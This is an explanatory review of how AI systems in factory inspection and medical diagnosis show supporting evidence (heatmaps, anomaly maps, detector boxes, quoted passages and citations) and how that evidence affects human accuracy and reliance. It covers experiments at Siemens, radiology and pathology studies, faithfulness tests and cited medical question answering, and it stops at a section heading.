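# Evidence Shown Alongside AI Decisions in Industrial Inspection and Medical Diagnosis: Design and Effect on Human Accuracy

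## What an evidence-linked output is and how its effect is measured

An evidence-linked output is an AI decision shown with the part of the input, or the source, that supposedly supports it. Factories use such outputs to inspect products, and hospitals use them to read scans and patient records. The evidence can be a coloured patch over a photograph, a box on an X-ray or a sentence from a patient's notes. Developers add it hoping that users will follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether it has this effect in experiments with factory workers, doctors and lay volunteers.

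In an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to approve or reject 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, some of which had missing, wrong or faulty components. One group worked with plain AI, which means the AI's output without any evidence. They saw each photograph with a quality score between 0 (almost certainly defective) and 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers had explained that a score below 90 pointed to a likely defect and that the AI could make mistakes. A worker who saw a score of 40 still had to search the whole board for the defect. The other group saw the same photographs and scores, plus a coloured overlay on the places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. These workers could check whether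 the colour marked a defect, such as an empty socket, or only a speck of dust, which gave them a reason to approve the board despite the score.

The same team gave 113 radiologists in the United States 50 chest X-rays and asked whether each showed at least one lung lesion, a patch of abnormal tissue that is often small enough to miss. With plain AI, the radiologists saw each X-ray with a score from 0 to 100, where a low number meant a probable lesion. With evidence added, they also saw colour over the regions that most affected the score.

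Such an overlay is a heatmap. The one on the circuit boards was an anomaly map, a heatmap of how far each part of an image departs from examples of faultless products. Both are local explanations, meaning evidence about this one case. A prototype explanation shows a typical or similar past example for comparison, such as an earlier film with a confirmed lesion. Methods of computing heatmaps vary in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the model in fact used. A heatmap could cover a real lesion even though the model based its score on something else.

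### Who the explanation is for

Explanations of AI also serve engineers and auditors, who don't have to decide about any particular board or scan. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, choosing input features and improving training data among their uses for developers. If a heatmap highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, for example, the engineer has found a fault in the model. Auditors and regulators want rigorous documentation that a system complies with legal and ethical standards, and the same paper warns that this formality may conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

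The dispute over evidence-linked outputs is about how they affect the person making the decision. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which looks at hospital software under the European Union's AI Act, describes most clinicians as novice users who need comprehensible, plausible and correct explanations. An explanation can be plausible but incorrect, or correct but implausible, and much of the disagreement is about what users do in those cases. Medical researchers also mostly study decision support. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found that 50 of 82 studies dealt with decision support, 24 with judging what a system can do, three with improving the model and one with auditing. Success at one purpose doesn't guarantee success at another. A heatmap that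 helps an engineer find a flaw by comparing a thousand images may do little for a radiologist who spends about ten seconds on each film, as those in the X-ray experiment did.

### Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases a reader catches, and specificity is the share of sound cases a reader passes. The X-ray set had seven films with a lesion and 43 without. At the cutoff of 90, the AI alone caught five of the seven, a sensitivity of 71.4%. It passed 40 of the 43 healthy films, a specificity of 93.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 82.2%.

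Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, was 45 out of 50, or 90%. A reader who called every film healthy would miss every lesion but still score 86% on ordinary accuracy. Their balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than a coin toss. However, balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so a reader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity gets the same score as one with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Senoner and colleagues regarded a miss as worse than a false alarm in both of their experiments, so they reported the detection rate (sensitivity) separately.

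### Which comparison isolates the evidence

An experimenter can measure the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone, the human with the AI's advice, and the human with the AI's advice plus evidence. Comparing the first and last shows the combined effect of the advice and the evidence. Comparing the AI alone with either assisted human shows whether the person adds anything. To measure the effect of the evidence itself, the experimenter has to compare the two assisted conditions and keep the AI's advice identical in both, so that only the evidence differs.

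Some studies test the same people under several conditions. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, first unaided, then with the AI's answer and its confidence, and then with up to 12 boxes around the regions that counted most towards that answer. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compared eight clinicians' decisions without AI, with a dose recommendation alone, and with the recommendation plus an explanation. This design needs fewer specialists, who are scarce. But if the evidence always comes last, practice may account for some of the gain. Randomly assigning people to separate groups, as in the Siemens experiment, avoids this problem.

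Many medical studies have no plain-AI condition. A recent example is *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* by Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026). Thirty emergency clinicians, radiologists and radiographers from four British hospital trusts read 150 head CT scans, 98 of which showed a critical abnormality such as a bleed or a skull fracture. They read every scan unaided, then read them all again two weeks later with a commercial tool called qER. When qER detects abnormalities, it gives a summary of them, followed by the image slices with an overlay on each location.

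With qER, sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.8% and specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. A typical reader would therefore catch about seven more abnormal scans and wrongly flag three more normal ones. Balanced accuracy rose by less than one point. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate abnormal from normal scans across all possible thresholds, did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that readers became more willing to call a scan abnormal but no better at distinguishing abnormal scans from normal ones.

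They suggest that clinicians used the overlay as an alert to recheck areas they might have missed, but a line of text reporting a haemorrhage could have prompted this just as well. Nobody in the study saw the summary without the overlay, so the data can't separate the effects of the two. (Qure.ai, which makes qER, supported the study and employs some of its authors.) The same limit applies to *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, in which six intensive-care doctors looked for air around the lung, first unaided and then immediately after with AI heatmaps.

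AI-REACT also shows that the tool's effect on accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Abnormal scans made up 65% of the set, and on that mix ordinary accuracy rose by two to three percentage points with the tool. If only one scan in ten were abnormal and readers kept the same sensitivity and specificity, accuracy would fall with the tool from about 84% to 80%, because most scans would be normal and readers flag normal scans more often when they use it.

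### Reliance and the accuracy formula

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. For example, a doctor can distrust a tool and still have to use it. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

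Counting how often people agree with the AI does not reliably reveal either fault. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a user who follows it in seven. If the user follows the seven correct recommendations and overrules the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the user follows all three wrong recommendations and overrules three correct ones, only four decisions are correct.

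So the two kinds of advice need separate accounts. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the user's accuracy on those cases, and w the user's accuracy on the rest. The user's overall accuracy A is

A = p·c + (1−p)·w

In a yes-or-no decision, c is the share of right advice that the user follows and w is the share of wrong advice that the user overrules. The rate of under-reliance is then 1−c and the rate of over-reliance is 1−w. Now add evidence and leave the advice as it was. Since p stays the same, subtracting the accuracy with plain AI from the accuracy with evidence leaves

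ΔA = p·Δc + (1−p)·Δw

where Δ stands for the change that the evidence brings.

In a hypothetical example, an inspector checks 100 boards with an AI that is right on 90. With the AI's advice alone, the inspector follows 80% of the right advice and overrules 60% of the wrong advice, which makes 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions. With a heatmap added, the inspector follows 90% of the right advice but overrules only 40% of the wrong advice, which makes 81 + 4 = 85. Accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but the inspector now accepts six of the AI's ten errors instead of four. If the factory keeps a human in the process to catch the AI's errors, the heatmap has made that safeguard worse, and the overall accuracy figure does not show this.

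The radiologists in the X-ray experiment followed this pattern. Senoner and colleagues found that those with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the AI's correct advice, compared with 72.4% for those with plain AI. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong advice, compared with 57.7%. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 films, so p was 0.9 and the formula gives a gain of about eight points in ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy rose less, by 4.7 points, because both groups caught 90.4% of lesions and the whole gain came from healthy films, which were 86% of the set but count for half of balanced accuracy. The drop in overruling is based on five films, so its size is uncertain.

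Accuracy can rise even when users haven't learned which advice to believe. If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who follows a random half of its recommendations will be correct 50% of the time, and someone who follows a random 90% will be correct 66% of the time. Evidence that only made people agree with the AI more often would produce that improvement.

Measuring w is complicated because users who follow wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided, in which case the AI didn't mislead them. Some experimenters therefore ask for one decision before the advice and another after it. For this design, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as starting with the correct answer and giving it up for the AI's wrong one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a before-and-after design, and 20 tested novices. Schoeffer and colleagues object that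 people may cling to their first answer and that many real decisions don't include one. Over-reliance rates from before-and-after studies aren't comparable with rates from studies that ask for only one decision, made with the advice.

### How the share of wrong advice can decide the result

Experimenters often choose p themselves. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) used a model for loan decisions that was 85% accurate, but showed each participant eight right recommendations and four wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) fixed the AI's accuracy at 80% to keep it close to what people achieved unaided. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) showed participants four right answers and four wrong ones. One good reason to choose p is that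 an 85% accurate model makes about two mistakes in 12 loans, which is too few to show how a person handles mistakes.

The choice still feeds straight into the headline. Suppose the invented inspector's habits stay fixed, so that the heatmap always adds ten points on right advice and takes away 20 on wrong advice. Only the mix of advice changes:

| Share of advice that is right | Where this share comes from | Change in overall accuracy |
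|---|---|---|
| 50% | *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* | −5 points |
| 66.7% | Jakubik and colleagues | 0 |
| 80% | *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* | +4 points |
| 90% | Invented inspector | +7 points |

With the same heatmap and the same user behaviour, a study would find harm, no effect or a benefit depending on the AI's error rate. If a study reports c and w separately, a factory or hospital can estimate the effect using its own system's error rate. The estimate is still approximate because people adjust to the AI they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which users relied too much on a capable AI and too little on a weak one.

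## How systems mark regions in images, and whether the marks show what the model used

The overlays that Senoner and colleagues showed factory workers and radiologists looked much alike, but software can compute such marks in very different ways. It can work backwards from a prediction, measure how far a product departs from good examples, or learn to locate lesions and defects from examples that people marked by hand. The method determines what a user can safely conclude from the mark.

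### Heatmaps from a classifier's gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that medical researchers still widely use to explain convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. These networks turn an image into many small grids of numbers called feature maps, each with high numbers where a certain visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last set of these maps, which in some networks measure only 14 by 14 cells.

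The software first picks a class, such as "lesion". For every cell of every feature map it computes the gradient, which is how fast the class score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map k to get a single weight for that map:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

Here y is the class score, A_k(i,j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells. The software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets any negative result to zero:

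L = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k)

Finally it enlarges L to the size of the image and turns the numbers into colours.

Suppose a model has two 2 × 2 feature maps. The gradients for map 1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.5, and those for map 2 are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, which average −0.25. Because the first average is positive and the second is negative, the pattern in map 1 counts as evidence for a lesion and the pattern in map 2 counts as evidence against it.

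| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

The heatmap colours the top-left quarter of the image and leaves the rest clear. The bottom-right cell held evidence against a lesion, but the last step removed it because its value was negative. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and because maps that kept them sometimes covered more than the chosen object. A radiologist therefore sees only the evidence that raised the lesion score.

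Some networks compute a class score by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) discusses these networks. Before clipping, the cells of their heatmap add up to the class score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor. In the example above, they add up to 2. The heatmap therefore can't be used as an independent check on the score, because a mistaken high score also comes with bright cells.

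### Anomaly maps from a memory of faultless parts

Grad-CAM needs a classifier trained on labelled examples. Factories usually have plenty of photographs of defect-free products but can't list in advance every way a product might fail. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduces PatchCore, a method for this situation.

PatchCore uses a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs, with no further training on the product. For each small patch of each photograph of a faultless part, the network produces a list of numbers describing the patch and its surroundings, and the software stores these lists in a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses a version with 784 patches per image, so 200 to 300 photographs yield about 200,000 lists. The software then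 removes some of the lists, choosing which to keep so that every discarded list still has a close match in the bank.

When a new part arrives, the software computes its patches in the same way and measures the distance from each one to the nearest stored patch. If a patch over an empty socket had the values (2, 7) and the nearest stored patch had (2, 3), the distance would be 4, although real lists of values are much longer. The part's anomaly score is the largest of these distances, adjusted for how unusual the nearest stored patch is. To draw the map, the software places each distance at its patch's position, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it.

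Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 sets of product images. It separated images with defects from those without almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of up to 99.6%. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) applies PatchCore to medical images.

The same distances produce the score and the map, so the hottest patch on the map is the one that set the score. The map is faithful by construction in this limited sense. But distance measures only how much a patch differs from the stored ones, so a speck of dust can score as high as a scratch. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection* describes a method that lets people correct the memory bank without changing the network.

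### One board from camera to screen

On a hypothetical inspection line that uses this method, a camera photographs a circuit board, and the software crops the picture and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. If the board is 22 centimetres wide, that leaves about one pixel per millimetre, so engineers who need to inspect fine solder joints have to process the board in sections. The network divides the picture into 28 by 28 patches, and each patch gets a distance. Most distances are below 2, but the patch over an empty socket has a distance of 6, so the board scores 6.

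The engineers set the threshold at 4 after scoring boards whose condition they knew. This board scored 6, so the software sends it to an operator. The software may first convert the score to a scale that is easier to read, such as the quality score from 0 to 100 that the Siemens workers saw. A lower threshold would catch fainter defects but also stop more good boards.

The operator's screen shows the photograph, the score, the verdict, the overlay and a reference picture of a faultless board. An easily overlooked design choice is how to convert distances into colours. If the software stretches the colours so that the highest patch on every board turns red, even a perfect board whose maximum distance is 1.5 gets a red spot. Starting the colours at the threshold keeps that board clear. The reference picture can be the same for every board, or, if the software records which photograph each stored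 patch came from, it can show the faultless patch that best matches the suspicious one.

*XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection*, by Clement, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a similar system for inspection outside a factory. Field engineers photograph equipment with a mobile app, and a model in the cloud identifies the equipment and estimates its condition. A web app can show users heatmaps of the model's output.

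### Changing the image to see what matters

Software can also find influential regions by altering the image and running the model again. The simplest version, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. If covering a shadow on an X-ray cuts the lesion score from 0.9 to 0.3, and covering a rib leaves it at 0.9, the shadow gets a high value and the rib gets zero. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps closely resembled occlusion maps and took far less computation.

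More elaborate methods hide many combinations of regions. LIME masks random sets of segments and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's score from the segments left visible. Each segment's coefficient determines its colour. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, used 10,000 altered copies of each image for LIME. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among team members. It credits each part of the image with its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Calculating this exactly is impractical for images, so programs approximate it.

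*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, found that gradient methods are fast enough for near real-time inspection but coarse, while methods that alter the image give finer detail but need more computation. Methods that alter the image can also miss evidence that is spread across it. When tumour fills a whole image, covering one part barely changes the model's output, because the rest still shows tumour. Da Silva found that LIME, one such method, gave these images low values throughout, although the model's answer was based on tissue visible everywhere.

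### Boxes from detectors and boxes from people

A detector is a network whose output includes locations. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn boxes around lesions or defects, until its boxes match theirs. For a new image, it returns each box's coordinates, label and confidence score. Segmentation models, such as the one Clement and colleagues used on photographs of pylons and power lines, work similarly but return outlines instead of boxes.

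The box is part of the detector's output. It shows where the detector places a nodule, but not which image features led to that placement. Explaining the box requires a separate heatmap, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) examines such heatmaps.

Boxes can also come from heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells of a Grad-CAM heatmap whose values were at least 15% of its maximum, then drew a box around the largest connected area, although their network was trained without boxes. The boxes in the retina experiment described earlier marked the regions that counted most towards the AI's grade, so they were explanations. A researcher who knows the right answer can also draw a box by hand for an experiment, without using a model to place it.

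All of these marks look much the same on a screen. If readers improve with hand-drawn boxes, the experiment shows that accurate marks can help them, but not that Grad-CAM would, because Grad-CAM might mark a different area.

### Similar cases, concepts and altered images

Evidence can also be other images. In similar-image retrieval, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the software finds the stored cases with the closest lists. A doctor then sees the new scan next to old ones with confirmed diagnoses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists weaknesses of such example-based methods, including that they depend on the quality of those lists and that some don't explain the model's reasoning at all. The classifier may have reached its answer for reasons unrelated to the retrieved cases.

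A prototype network learns a set of typical image patches during training and scores a new image by its similarity to them, so the prototype shown on the screen contributed to the result. Da Silva points out that developers have to change and retrain the model to add prototypes, which is a problem for hospitals that already use a certified one. The network's similarity scores may also differ from a specialist's judgment. The pathology paper recommends checking whether pathologists agree that the prototypes are relevant.

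*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) treats concept-based explanations as a separate category. A concept-based model first estimates features that a specialist would name, such as an irregular border, and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates. A doctor who disagrees about the border can see how much the diagnosis depends on it, but the estimates come from a network that the doctor can't inspect.

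Counterfactual images are altered copies that change the model's answer. Software might make the cell nuclei in a tissue image smaller and rounder until "tumour" becomes "normal". *SCALE* (2026), which develops this technique for whole pathology slides, argues that attention maps, the usual heatmaps for slides, mainly show where the evidence lies, not which tissue features drive the decision. A counterfactual can show those features. In colonoscopy, Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that counterfactuals could point out bubbles or faeces whose removal would make the AI more confident. But realistic tissue is hard to generate, and *SCALE* warns that an altered image may contain artefacts or biologically impossible structures, so an expert has to review it.

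### Tests of faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness that don't depend on whether a heatmap looks right. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a faithful heatmap should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

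Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that produces sharper pictures, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. People had found them convincing because they expect the evidence for an object, such as a bird, to lie on its outline.

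*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this, finding that the result of the random-weight test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper also pointed out that researchers generally don't know what the correct map would be.

Passing is a low bar, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong region. Deletion tests are stricter. The software removes the patches that the heatmap ranks highest and records how fast the model's confidence falls, since removing what the model used should lower its confidence most. It is hard to decide what should replace the removed patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven heatmap methods on a breast MRI classifier and filled the gaps in several ways.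 They measured the area under the confidence curve, where a smaller area means a faster fall. With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order of removal scored 0.355, so the heatmap seemed barely better than random. When they removed patches from the network's computation altogether, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

This is probably because black patches make the image so unlike anything in the training data that the classifier's confidence collapses wherever they are placed. The choice of filling also changed which method ranked first. The test used only one classifier, which was right in just 57% of test cases, but it shows that a claim of faithfulness means little unless the researchers report how they removed the regions. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that researchers have barely investigated the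 validity of heatmaps of whole pathology slides.

### Agreement with experts' outlines

Researchers more often compare heatmaps with what specialists would mark. In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren, Pranav Rajpurkar and others tested seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays. The heatmaps did worse than the human experts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Chapagai and colleagues have since used the same radiologists' outlines with newer models. On 520 findings, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

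Such a comparison measures plausibility. If the model relied on a hospital label in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap would miss the lesion and score badly. Da Silva therefore measured both plausibility and faithfulness on images of lymph nodes, some of which contained breast cancer that had spread. For plausibility, he compared the heatmaps with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 images and divided the area they shared by the total area that either covered. For faithfulness, he masked the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averaged the fall in the model's probability of cancer.

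| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Average fall in probability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |

The overlap figures are for the best of three networks, and the falls in probability are averages over all three. Grad-CAM++, which weights each cell separately instead of averaging over the map, agreed best with the pathologists. An overlap of 0.52 means two areas of equal size share about two-thirds of their surface. SHAP was the most faithful by this test, but da Silva filled the masked pixels with the image's mean value, and a different fill might have changed the ranking. In Clement and colleagues' tests on pylons and power lines, Grad-CAM++ also had the best overlap with the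 annotated objects, but a related method called HiResCAM was the most faithful.

da Silva also found that more accurate networks had heatmaps closer to the pathologists' outlines, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of disease. With only three networks, all of which had learned from the same images, this is weak evidence. The overlap scores also come only from tumours that the networks had classified correctly. They can't show whether a well-placed heatmap is a sign that the answer is right, which is what a doctor with a doubtful case would want to know.

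### Whether a well-placed heatmap signals a correct answer

Thijssen and colleagues studied this question using 2,133 colonoscopy images of 376 polyps. Four algorithms classified each polyp as benign or premalignant, and the researchers measured how much of each Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the polyp rather than the surrounding bowel. For all four algorithms, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose with the share of the heatmap on the polyp, by between 1.3% and 3.9% for each extra percentage point.

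For the best algorithm, which was right on 79.3% of images, having ten more percentage points of the heatmap on the polyp would correspond to an accuracy of about 81%, which is a small difference to act on. Heatmaps that left more of the polyp uncovered went with correct answers in the best algorithm, perhaps because its heatmaps were small and focused, but with wrong answers in another.

Thijssen and colleagues suggest that a doctor could reposition the endoscope when the heatmap lies mostly off the polyp. Nobody in the study tried this, and a poor image might cause both the misplaced heatmap and the wrong diagnosis. All four algorithms also performed worse than a program that always answered "premalignant" would have, because more than nine in ten of the polyps were premalignant.

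Chapagai and colleagues found heatmaps to be a much less reliable guide to whether a network was right. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and checked 303,768 decisions by each, at that hospital and at sites in California and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flag, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from false alarms. At the training hospital, this measure scored 0.484 and 0.524 for the two networks, where 0.5 is chance. The distance between the network's own score and its threshold did better, at 0.646 and 0.660.

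At the Vietnamese hospitals, the convolutional network's heatmaps helped identify wrong flags, but its scores helped more. There, 56.6% of flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most decisive scores cut this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly increased the proportion of wrong flags. Both networks had passed the random-weight test.

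However, their measure is crude because it records only whether the colour lies on the chest, not whether it lies on a lesion. Nearly all the convolutional network's heatmaps passed. A false alarm about a nodule usually comes from something in the lungs that resembles one, so its heatmap can pass too. But in a colonoscopy image, a heatmap on the bowel wall has missed the object in question, which may be why position gave some information there. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) used a finer test, comparing heatmaps with radiologists' boxes. They also warn that a heatmap can look plausible when the prediction is wrong.

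### Whether an unfaithful mark can still help

Suppose a heatmap covers a real nodule, but the model raised its score because of a label in the corner of the film. If a radiologist checks the marked area, then finds and reports the nodule, it doesn't matter for this patient how the model arrived at its score. A mark's usefulness as a pointer depends on how often it lands on the lesion and whether the reader can judge what is there. A good detector may therefore serve a radiologist better than a heatmap that faithfully shows what a classifier used.

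The same mark does harm if the radiologist concludes from it that the model recognised the nodule and can be trusted on the next film. If that film has the label but no nodule, the model will still flag it. A faithful heatmap would have highlighted the label on the first film, which would help a hospital decide whether to use the model. But a radiologist searching for the nodule needs a mark on the nodule, and a mark elsewhere can draw attention away from it.

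False alarms are the harder case for pointers because a film with no lesion has no right place for the mark. The colour may cover a blood vessel or a rib crossing that looks a little like a nodule, and the reader has to reject the AI's suggestion from the tissue alone. An inspector who finds dust under the colour can do this easily, but a doctor looking at a faint shadow often can't.

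## How systems link answers to text, and whether written evidence helps doctors

Written evidence should be easier to check than a coloured patch on an image, because a doctor can read a quoted sentence and decide whether it supports the AI's answer. A system can pick out passages from a patient's record, search guidelines or manuals and cite them, or have a language model write out its reasons. The reader can check quotations and citations against their sources, but has to check written reasons against the case itself.

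### Selecting passages from a patient's record

If a patient asks why the hospital stopped his blood thinner, a simple program can search his notes much as similar-image retrieval searches old scans. It converts the question and each sentence in the notes into lists of numbers, then returns the sentences whose lists are closest to the question's. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* used such a program as a baseline, with answers of up to 75 words. The program only copies sentences, so it can't add anything that isn't in the notes. But a sentence can resemble the question without answering it. "Warfarin stopped on day three" closely matches the question, though the reason may be in a sentence about black stools that doesn't mention warfarin.

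The same paper tested three ways for a language model to answer from the notes. The model could write the answer and citations together, write the answer first and add citations later, or see only sentences already chosen from the notes. These methods are likely to differ in how well the citations reflect what the model based its answer on. A model that adds citations later looks for sentences that agree with the answer it has already given, so a cited sentence may support the answer without having influenced it. A model that sees only the chosen sentences is more likely to depend on them, although it can still add information from its training. A doctor who only wants to check whether the answer is true can use either kind of citation.

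### One clinical question from search to cited answer

Guidelines and journals hold far more text than a model can usefully read for each question, so the system searches them first. The usual form of this design is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts documents into chunks and uses the same kind of comparison to fetch those closest to the question, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes. The language model then writes its answer from those chunks. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a framework for designing and evaluating medical systems that cite their sources.

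In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the searching as well. They split four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease, into sections, and a model wrote a summary of about 250 characters for each.

When a doctor asks a question, such as what blood pressure to aim for in a 50-year-old man with hypertension and chronic kidney disease, the search model reads the summaries and picks the relevant sections, about four per question on average. Each test question came from a known section, so the researchers could check whether the search had found it. The model found the right section for 91.9% of questions, compared with 72.5% for a keyword search that returned five sections and 79.7% for a search that compared text as lists of numbers.

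A second model receives the question and the full text of those sections. It must follow each claim with the section's identifier and a word-for-word quote, which the screen can show as a numbered link. In one answer printed by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave this patient a target below 130/80 mm Hg, with a citation. It added, without a citation, that this was a Class I recommendation with strong evidence for the upper number and only expert opinion for the lower one. The doctor could quickly check the target from the citation but would have to open the guideline to check the strength of the evidence.

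A program can compare a quote with the cited section letter by letter. Deciding whether the quote proves the claim requires understanding the text, and the researchers used another language model for this. On a sample of 70 claims, its judgments agreed closely with those of two human readers, who had both co-written the paper.

### A fault on a production line

The same design can help a technician find a fault. In a hypothetical factory, an oven that solders components to circuit boards stops with an alarm for low temperature in one zone. The technician enters the alarm code, and the software searches the manufacturer's manual and the factory's maintenance log. The manual lists a faulty sensor, a failed heater and a blocked fan as possible causes. In March, a colleague logged that he had replaced the sensor and the alarm had cleared. The model recommends replacing the sensor and cites the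 manual and the log entry.

Both citations are real, and both support the sentences they follow. But two days after the March entry the alarm came back, and another colleague fixed it by replacing the heater's relay. If the search misses that second entry, the technician will fit the wrong part. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, separates the questions of whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The March entry fails only on adequacy, so comparing the quote with the log would not reveal the problem. Unlike most doctors, the technician can settle the question in a few minutes by measuring the sensor.

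### Citations to sources that don't exist

A language model that doesn't search writes its references from memory, and some match no real publication. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5, asked for citations in seven formats, and looked them up in PubMed, a large index of medical papers. In three styles common in medical journals, 61.4% to 83.3% of the citations matched a paper, compared with 44.6% to 50.4% in APA and MLA, which are more common outside medicine. Some unmatched citations may be for real papers but contain an error, or be for sources that PubMed doesn't list.

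When the researchers asked the models for only PubMed identification numbers, every citation matched a paper, probably because almost any number in the index's range belongs to one. These citations would all have passed a test of whether sources exist, but judged by their titles and abstracts, 96.3% of the papers GPT-4o cited and 85.7% of those GPT-5 cited didn't support the claim. For example, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery to support a statement about skin moisturisers.

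Web search largely prevents models from inventing sources. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical citations. With web search, 99.2% of GPT-4's links worked, compared with 41.3% to 69.2% for four models without search. The researchers looked for archived copies of a sample of the dead links and found very few, so most had probably never existed.

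### Real sources that don't support the sentence

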